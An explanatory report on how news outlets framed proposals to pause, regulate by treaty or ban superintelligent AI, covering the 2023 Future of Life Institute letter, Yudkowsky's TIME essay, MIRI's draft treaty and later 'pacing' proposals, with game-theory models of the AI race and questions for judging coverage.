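# How news coverage has presented an AI pause, treaty or ban as a way out of the race

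## The proposals, the race and three ways to report them

Since March 2023, campaigners and scientists have asked governments and companies to pause AI development, limit it by treaty, or ban its most advanced form. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies also began asking for a slower pace. Most of these requests concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The people making them fear that developers could lose control of such a system, with consequences as severe as human extinction. Few readers will look up the original letters and draft treaties, so most depend on journalists, who can present a proposal as feasible, as naive, or as a gesture that changes nothing.

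### Four different requests

The word "pause" stretches easily over all of these proposals, but they ask different people to do different things.

| Proposal | Who must act | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (2023 letter) | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not | At least six months | Left open |
| Prohibition (2025 statement) | Left open | Until two conditions hold | Left open |
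| Treaty (2025 draft) | States, led by the US and China | Possibly decades | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| Pacing (2026 essays and statement) | Companies, then governments | No fixed term | Outside evaluators inside the companies |

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large technological risks, called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter gave no method of verifying it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* added that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

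In October 2025, the same institute asked for more in a shorter statement. The AI Safety Newsletter printed the text, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has consented.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. States would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that several models of 2025 had already passed, and would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025)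 outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit the chips, intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones, and states could respond to violations with sanctions or, ultimately, by disrupting the offending project. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise the same number of operations would produce a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for these measures does not exist, so they propose building up to them in stages.

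Pacing is the mildest of the four proposals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so it would be wrong to report that he wants a pause.

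Pacing can also begin in one country. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability. The group suggests that US regulation might come first and lead to an international agreement.

### Why a race makes restraint hard

A race is a competition in which each side fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

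Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can model this fear in two quite different ways. In both, two developers, A and B, must each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
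| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, racing brings A 4 and pausing brings 3, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing brings 2 and pausing brings 1, so A still races. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when both could have had 3 by pausing. More trust would not change this. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is 1 more whatever *p* is.

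*Assurance game*

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so winning alone is worth less than a joint pause. This might be the case if the winner ran a serious risk of losing control of what it had built. A does best to pause if B pauses (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. Pausing is now worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause.

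In the prisoner's dilemma, "the others will not stop" settles the matter, because B will race and A would race even if B were certain to pause. In the assurance game, the same sentence is a prediction, possibly a self-fulfilling one, and it raises the practical questions of how A would find out what B is doing and what would convince B that A had stopped.

Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are in, and the answer depends largely on how dangerous each government believes the technology to be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, concludes that countries are more likely to speed up when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived costs are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *The Manhattan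 Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues outright that the two countries are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It reasons that a system strong enough to defeat every rival army would also be the worst one to lose control of, which weakens the case for racing. It grants that beliefs could still lead a state to race. For example, a government will go ahead if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back.

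Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat that belief as a variable. They set the value of a safe victory at 1, measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale, and assume that a state that wins by racing runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas make a race the only stable outcome if the harm is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the other to. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. When the states are unequal, the leader may also pause while the laggard races.

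These are thresholds in a model with two players and a single move, and nobody knows what number a real government would use. Two of the seven researchers also hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. But the model shows that the claim "each country gains by racing" depends on quantities, which a person can dispute without being naive about power.

Even in an assurance game, each side needs confidence that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman explain that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes cheating visible, so neither side can expect to race while the other holds back. But they also draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections revealing enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat any attempt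 at arms control for AI in general. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, whose development would probably look different from ordinary civilian work.

A specialist who doubts a treaty on those grounds gives readers reasons they can assess, but dismissals are often shorter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty "seems fanciful to me". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, quotes that line and disputes it. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what the difficulty is when some of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

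### What a frame is

The definition of framing that best fits this material comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. A text need not address all four.

What journalists leave out matters as much as what they include. Entman's example is American news before the 1991 Gulf War. Politicians debated two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: going to war soon, or trying sanctions first and probably going to war later. Reporters covered both sides. No leading politician pushed for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by ordinary news standards it was not a story, and without coverage no politician felt pressure to take it up.

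The AI race can work the same way. A reporter can compare America's and China's chances fairly without ever mentioning that both might stop. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) looked for four frames in American news about AI from 2012 to 2020. Competition was the most common of the four, although more than 95 percent of the articles used none of them. They warned that a competitive narrative could undermine international work on standards and safety.

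Entman cautions that scattering a few opposing facts through a story is not enough to challenge its frame. He also notes that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" that it influenced anyone who read it.

### Five questions to put to a story

1. Can a reader learn from the story what the proposal requires? That means who would have to stop doing what, for how long, and under whose inspection.
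2. Whom did the journalist ask about feasibility, and did anyone answer the objection? An arms inspector and an investor know different things. If a critic objects that China will not stop, readers need to know whether the proposal would bind China.
3. Which precedent does the journalist give? The drafters of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, while Amodei points to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A failed precedent counts too, if the reader learns why it failed.
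4. Is there a next step? A bill or a round of talks is one. "World leaders must act" is not.
5. How much of the story goes to the signatories and their motives? Fame and money are fair subjects, and the trouble starts when they crowd out the proposal.

A story presents the proposal as achievable if it answers the first four questions well, even if it quotes opponents. It presents the proposal as naive if it leaves an objection about rivals or human nature unanswered and doesn't explain how the proposal would work. It presents the proposal as a gesture if it is mostly about who signed and what they stand to gain. Journalists often mix these readings, sometimes in one paragraph. None of these readings is wrong in itself. If the world really is in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a reporter is right to make an unenforced pause look naive. Asking these questions of hand-picked articles can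 show that a reading appeared in print, but measuring how often it appeared requires random samples.

What a reader might take away also depends on how the journalist treats the danger.

| | A way out is available | No way out is available |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is credible | A problem to work on | An invitation to fatalism |
| The danger is not credible | A cure for nothing, probably costly | Nothing to fear and nothing to do |

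Fatalism is the belief that the danger is real and that nothing can be done, so only the top right cell invites it. A columnist who calls a treaty foolish on the grounds that superintelligence is science fiction reassures readers, perhaps wrongly, while one who calls the danger real and the treaty foolish leaves them with a danger and no remedy. Whether readers then give up depends partly on efficacy, their belief that a remedy works and that someone can carry it out, which cannot be measured by reading the article.

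Here is an invented news paragraph, with invented people in it:

> More than 400 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and a film star, called on Tuesday for a treaty to halt work on superintelligent AI, which they say could end human life. "China isn't going to stop because some professors signed a letter," said a partner at a California investment firm. One of the organisers sold his AI company last year.

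Every sentence could be accurate, but the reader learns nothing about what the treaty would require states to do. The only person asked about feasibility is an investor, and his remark doesn't apply to a treaty, which would bind China as well. Nobody answers him or challenges the warning about the end of human life. The paragraph includes no precedent or next step, and much of it is about the laureates, the film star and the sale of the company. It mixes the naive and gesture readings and belongs in the top right cell.

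The reporter could have changed this without advocating for the proposal by adding: "Under the draft, each country would let the other's inspectors count its AI chips, which a former arms negotiator said both militaries would resist." This is still discouraging, but readers would learn what the obstacle is and who would have to concede.

### News, opinion and reviews

The five questions apply differently to news and opinion. A news reporter should describe the proposal accurately and cite a competent source on whether it could work, but need not endorse it. Opinion writers may call a proposal foolish or self-serving if they give reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes at length about Amodei's motives, noting that his company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and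 denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. His suspicion leads him to ask whether the industry should regulate itself at all, which is a question about who checks.

Book reviewers have to judge an argument and may spend half their space on the prose. They aren't expected to ask government officials for comment. But if the book ends with a remedy, a review that covers the danger and not the remedy leaves out part of the book.

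## The 2023 pause letter and what reporters said became of it

The Future of Life Institute released its letter on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, to begin at once, last at least six months and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it continued, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

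The letter's sentence on a moratorium matters most in a race, because a lab that pauses voluntarily has to trust its competitors to do the same, whereas a government can stop every lab on its territory at once. But a government cannot stop labs in other countries, and the letter does not explain how several governments would act together.

The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Over the same period, governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. A note to the letter lists precedents for a pause: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a germ new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, to study it).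 The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models. They agreed, and said that point had come.

### What the first reports told readers

Many people would have learned of the letter from a news agency's story, since other outlets reprint agency copy. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Associated Press (AP) story as *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023), and KSL ran the Reuters story as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. BBC News published *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*, The New York Times published *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), and WIRED published *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Kahn (2023) covered the letter for Fortune in *Elon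 Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Perrigo (2023) covered it for TIME in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Axios covered it twice, in *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and, a day later, in *AI's great "pause" debate*.

These nine are chosen examples, so the counts below describe nine articles and not the press as a whole.

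| Report | Musk in the headline | Government moratorium | Verification | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Yes | Quoted | Quoted | No |
| Reuters, in KSL | Yes | No | No | No |
| BBC News | Yes | Near the end | No | No |
| The New York Times | Yes | Quoted | No | No |
| Kahn, in Fortune | Yes | Quoted | Mentioned, with the gap noted | No |
| WIRED | No | Quoted | Quoted, with the gap noted | No |
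| Perrigo, in TIME | Yes | No | No | No |
| Axios, first day | Yes | Quoted | No | No |
| Axios, second day | No | In passing | No | Yes |

Six of the nine told readers that the signatories wanted governments to act if the labs did not. Only three mentioned verification. Kahn and WIRED covered it most usefully, pointing out that the letter does not explain how anyone would verify a pause, which a better proposal would have to do.

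Reuters left out the moratorium and was unclear about how long the pause would last. Its report, as KSL printed it, opened with a six-month pause and then described a pause lasting until safety protocols "were developed, implemented and audited by independent experts". Under the letter's proposal, the labs would do that work during the pause. The difference matters because a halt of at least six months has a date when people can review it, while a halt that lasts until auditors are satisfied could go on for years.

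Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, is in seven of the nine headlines, but he did not write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

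The list of signatories drew its own coverage for a day or two. Perrigo reported that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared on the list and then disappeared, and that TIME could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The institute later said that someone had shared the letter before its release date and that people had maliciously added false names.

Several reporters predicted in their own voice that nothing would come of the request. WIRED called a government moratorium within six months unlikely, without citing anyone. The New York Times called swift government action "a slim possibility" because lawmakers had done little to regulate AI. On the first day, Axios expected the appeal to policymakers to "land on deaf ears", since Congress was still struggling with social media. The next day, it called the coordination that a pause needs "extremely unlikely"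 and listed startup capitalism, gridlock in Washington and geopolitics as the obstacles.

These forecasts were right, and most came with reasons. But they were about what politicians would choose to do, and a reader could easily mistake them for findings about what politicians could do. Nobody who speaks about feasibility in the nine articles had negotiated or inspected an arms agreement. None of the articles names a technology that governments or scientists had paused before, although the letter's note lists four.

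Perrigo came nearest to mentioning one. His report ends on what he called the letter's "hopeful note", where the signatories write that society has paused other dangerous technologies and "can do so here". He also treated the danger as real, writing that many experts feared humanity was "sleepwalking into catastrophe". But he left out the moratorium and verification, so his readers didn't learn how a pause could work. WIRED's story was gloomier but did better on the five questions in the previous section. It set out the terms, noted what was missing and reported a concrete next step. Marc Rotenberg, a signatory who ran the Center for AI and Digital Policy, planned to ask the US Federal Trade Commission that week to investigate OpenAI and block upgrades to ChatGPT until safeguards were in place.

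### Objections and replies

The institute published its FAQs on 31 March, too late for first-day reporters to quote them, but The New York Times put objections to the signatories directly. One of them, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI systems, conceded to the paper that persuading the wider industry would be hard. "The letter is not perfect," he said. "But the spirit is exactly right."

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Axios identified as industry-funded, raised the subject of China, warning against pausing and "allowing China to gain an advantage". Nobody in the article answered him. In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by developing a powerful AI that may prove uncontrollable. The second answer amounts to saying that the race is an assurance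 game.

The six-month answer is weak because the Future of Life Institute admits in the same document that the governance work it wants "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause lasted until that work was done, it could exceed even the half-year or so that Scher and colleagues later thought a Chinese rival might need. The assurance-game answer is better, but it depends on Chinese leaders fearing loss of control as much as the signatories did, and the FAQs offer no evidence of that. The institute could have sent reporters to at least one person, Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and was among the letter's published signatories by May.

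Other critics thought the letter lacked the detail needed to act on it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the AP that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and "doesn't take the regulatory problems seriously". Kahn noted that the letter never defines what makes a system more powerful than GPT-4, and added that capability had tended to increase with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it. Two days later the Future of Life Institute suggested a similar measure, saying a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold of computation, but it did not give a number.

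Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, overstated his case when he told Axios that there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium". The letter has a paragraph of proposals, including liability rules and the tracking of computing power, but the article did not say so.

Much the same happened with Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that there was no realistic way to stop every team "unless governments step in", and that having governments pause a technology they do not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. The signatories agreed that a pause would need governments, which is why they asked for government action, but they disagreed with Ng about whether governments could be trusted with such a power. The second-day Axios article quoted Ng without mentioning that request, so he seemed to have found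 something the signatories had overlooked.

Other critics thought the letter described the wrong danger. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, the former Google ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bender objected, and Kahn quoted her as writing that the harms had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" and were about things such as the concentration of power and damage to the supply of reliable information. By the end of the week, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern about the letter, which cited their work.

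Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed with Bender about the hype and worried more about current models, which developers were connecting to the internet and whose mistakes could cost people money or injure them. He suspected that the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. BBC News quoted his complaint about "speculative, futuristic risk" alongside a statement from Russell, who listed disinformation, lost jobs and plagiarism before the loss of human control. Readers could see from the two statements that the men agreed on more than the headlines implied.

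None of this is an argument that a pause cannot work. Bender and Narayanan were at least as suspicious of the AI companies as the signatories were. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, told Reuters that she saw no need to "pull the handbrake" but wanted stricter transparency requirements for AI researchers. All three differed from Castro, who wanted the United States to press on. Axios reported that the letter had divided AI's critics.

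In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that people could work on both dangers. The list of signatories partly supports this. Marcus was more worried about criminals misusing "mediocre AI" than about superintelligence, and Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told WIRED that existential dangers did not concern him personally. But the reply does not address Narayanan's point about who gains. A company benefits if regulators and reporters believe its product is powerful enough to end civilisation, whatever the people giving the warning intend.

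How credible reporters found the danger also had little to do with how well they explained the remedy. The AP's story, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes both the call for a moratorium and the demand for verification. The AP also asks "Is this AI hysteria?" and answers that ChatGPT is "simply a text generator". Readers learned exactly what the signatories wanted, but were then given reason to think that the risk of runaway AI didn't justify it.

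Grimmelmann called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical", given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for the AI in its cars. Reuters reported on the first day that the Musk Foundation was the institute's primary funder, citing the European Union's transparency register. It later corrected this in its story about the disowned citations, saying the foundation was a major donor but not the primary one. The FAQs do not discuss Musk's interests, which was a poor decision because his name was in most of the headlines and his foundation was a donor.

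### A call to shut it all down

On the day the institute released the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later drafted the treaty described in the previous section. He thought a six-month pause was better than none but far too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Learning to build one safely, he wrote, could take 30 years or more.

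He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), cap the computing power anyone could use, lower the cap as algorithms improved and track every GPU sold. China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear exchange.

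Yudkowsky's proposal was much more specific than the letter. He said who must stop, for how long, how others could check, and what would happen to a country that went ahead. But the airstrike was the part most likely to end up in a headline. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics took its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, from that line, though the article's first sentence also mentions the cap and the tracking of chips. Business Insider used "shut it all down" instead and called Yudkowsky's article alarming.

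Of these examples, VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was the most hostile to the essay. VICE said Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. He had written that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre even if its owner might retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is a different proposal. VICE also reported his proposed cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", meaning electricity. On 31 March Yudkowsky complained that people were reading nuclear first strikes into an essay that contained none. VICE did quote the disputed passage at length, so a careful reader could have checked it.

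VICE also made the serious argument that an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese airstrike on one in Texas, would start a war between nuclear powers. Yudkowsky later conceded in his notes that striking a country outside an agreement would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 raid on an unfinished reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But VICE also called "asinine" the idea that one nuclear superpower could convince another to stop working on AI, and the danger of airstrikes does not settle whether diplomacy could achieve that. If both powers signed an agreement, neither would have a reason to bomb the other unless one of them cheated.

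VICE also thought the danger imaginary, describing Yudkowsky's remedy as "inventing a monster". Its readers would have had no reason to despair, though readers of Yudkowsky's essay might have. He wrote there that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened. In notes he added afterwards, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt it and that "I expect that we all die". He left open only the possibility that a coalition of nuclear states could still decide otherwise if enough people woke up and wanted to live. A reporter who quoted all of this faithfully would have described a credible danger with almost no way out, so if readers became fatalistic, the reporter's framing would not be the only cause.

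Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers worried about the same thing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about extinction from AI, one commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* predicted that the essay would "just alienate people". Another commenter sent it to four friends outside the field. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favoured drastically slowing development to be safe. A second also wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. This is only an anecdote, and polls and experiments are needed for better evidence of how readers respond.

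### A question at the White House

The essay came up at the White House press briefing the next day, where a serious question became a joke. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the official White House transcript, records the exchange. Jean-Pierre had just answered a reporter who asked whether the president would throw the first pitch at a baseball game, which both agreed was not a matter of life or death. Peter Doocy of Fox News then told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked, "Will you?"

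Jean-Pierre answered the question by pointing to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, before ChatGPT's public release. She also said "a comprehensive process" was under way, but did not say whether it included a moratorium.

Doocy next quoted Yudkowsky's line about everyone on Earth dying and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that it "does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he went on. "But is it?" She mentioned the comprehensive process again. Finally, he asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. That question departed from the essay, in which Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depends on whether an AI is conscious. Doocy never asked whether the government would consider an indefinite moratorium, and Jean-Pierre did not bring it up.

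Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presented the exchange as comedy, with a headline about a "Robot Apocalypse". Asher (2023) also led with the laughter in The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported the same exchange soberly and included Yudkowsky's call for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Mediaite and The Independent reported the laughter accurately, but a better lead from the same transcript would have been that the administration declined three times in a row to say anything specific about what the signatories or Yudkowsky wanted.

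### Six months later

The labs did not pause, and no government made them. Reporters returned to the letter in September 2023, when the proposed six months were up. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said that the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since the debate had deepened public unease. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) wrote for the news site Semafor that companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption" of AI.

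Gizmodo was harsher, joking in October 2023, "Luckily, the world listened," before adding "Just kidding". The web address of the Australian edition, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023), includes the words "didnt work" in reference to the letter, and both editions say the pause "was more like a firing gun".

"It didn't work" is correct as a verdict on whether labs paused, but the firing gun comparison suggests that the letter set off the acceleration. The race was already under way, as the signatories had complained in March, and the later rise in spending does not show that the letter caused it. Gizmodo's first example is Amazon's announcement that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The signatories had asked for a halt to training runs beyond GPT-4, not for an end to investment or chatbot sales. Amazon's money would presumably help pay for such runs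 later, so the example has some relevance, but it is evidence of the general AI boom rather than of whether labs complied with the letter.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, considered the letter a success. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he credited it with bringing concern about AI into the mainstream, but he still called the race "a race to the bottom" and wanted a pause. An anniversary post by the Future of Life Institute (2023) lists developments since the letter: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress on large-scale risks, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread concern.

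The list has the same flaw as Gizmodo's firing gun, because it cannot separate the letter's influence from everything else that happened that spring. The EU had proposed its law in 2021 and was negotiating it when the letter came out, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people on their own. The letter plausibly sped some of this up, and Axios thought it had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Tegmark was also judging the letter by a different standard from the one in its text, which asked for a pause. If the real aim was to start a debate, critics who had called the letter a gesture were partly right, although a gesture can be worth making.

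The failure of this pause shows less about pauses in general than the follow-up stories implied. In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs would have raced whatever the letter said. They would also have raced in an assurance game, because they couldn't verify that rivals had stopped and no government was compelling them to, so each lab had good reason to expect the others to carry on. We therefore can't infer from the result which game the labs were playing.

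The missing explanation was also fairly easy to find. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, a report on a later, shorter statement about extinction, noted that the pause letter "did not have many signatures from the leading A.I. labs". Most of the people who would have had to stop had not agreed to, and the governments that could have made them did not try. The letter's failure is therefore a fair precedent for other unenforced appeals but a poor one for a treaty with inspectors.

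### The signatory who built a lab

In June 2023 Musk told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to go on record, Fortune (2023) reported. By 12 July, less than four months after the letter appeared, Fortune (2023) was covering the launch of his AI company, xAI. Two years later, xAI presented its model Grok 4 as "the world's most powerful AI model", according to Fortune (2025). Booth (2025) wrote in TIME that the company had turned a disused factory in Memphis into the world's largest supercomputer in 122 days and then doubled its GPUs to 200,000.

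Musk had signed a call for restraint without expecting any, then entered the race and announced that he was ahead. That makes it easy to present the pause as a gesture, but his conduct fits more than one explanation. He may have signed to slow OpenAI, a company he had co-founded and fallen out with. Or he may have wanted everyone to stop, judged that they wouldn't, and preferred racing to watching others race, as a player in the assurance game does when trust is low. He had been warning about the race for years, and in 2017 he called competition between countries for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.

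Musk's motives matter to whether he can be trusted, but they have no bearing on whether governments could have enforced a moratorium. They are also not evidence about Bengio or Russell, who did not start rival labs that summer. Reporters had tied the proposal's reputation to Musk's by putting him in the headline in March, and his later behaviour damaged both.

### Two summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China both attended. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a campaigners' list, links to some of the coverage. New Scientist reported that countries had agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and The National reported that China and the United States would set out their positions on safety. Computer Weekly reported that critics were already calling the summit a missed opportunity, and CNBC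 ran a guide to who was going that named Musk first. None of the headlines in the list's links mentions a pause, a treaty or a ban.

The list leans towards complaints because the people who compiled it were promoting an open letter about the summit's neglect of workers and civil society. Headlines are also weak evidence of what the articles contain. Still, the headlines suggest that a reader could follow the summit quite closely as a story about who attended, without coming across the idea that the countries attending might agree to stop anything.

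At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty, and reporters were right to treat international agreement as difficult. But neither summit offered governments a limit on AI development to sign or refuse.

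## Reviews of the treaty proposed in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, two and a half years after his essay in TIME, Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and it ends by proposing an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

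### What the treaty would require

The treaty's controls start with the expensive, specialised chips that are needed in the thousands to train the most capable models. According to *Book Review*, on the AI news site Transformer, the book proposes that an international authority monitor any cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives fuller terms and raises the limit to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. The authors call the draft an illustration and its numbers their best guesses.

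Each member country would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared facility and send a list of the chips to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's inspectors would check what the chips were doing, using methods such as cameras and power measurements. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

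The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require advance reporting above 10^22, the same main limits as in the later MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. The agency's council could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, by a two-thirds vote.

Under the treaty's limits on chips and training, a small owner could avoid reporting a training run but could hardly train a banned model in secret. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would pass the reporting threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the banned level. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. After three years of this, the same 16 chips could take under two months to train a model as capable as one banned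 today.

The treaty would therefore restrict research too. Governments would ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, faster AI chips and forms of AI outside machine learning. The agency could interview researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. These are heavy restrictions on people who may have no interest in superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

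Countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and let the agency remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation and then an inspection, which the council could order by majority vote. The suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

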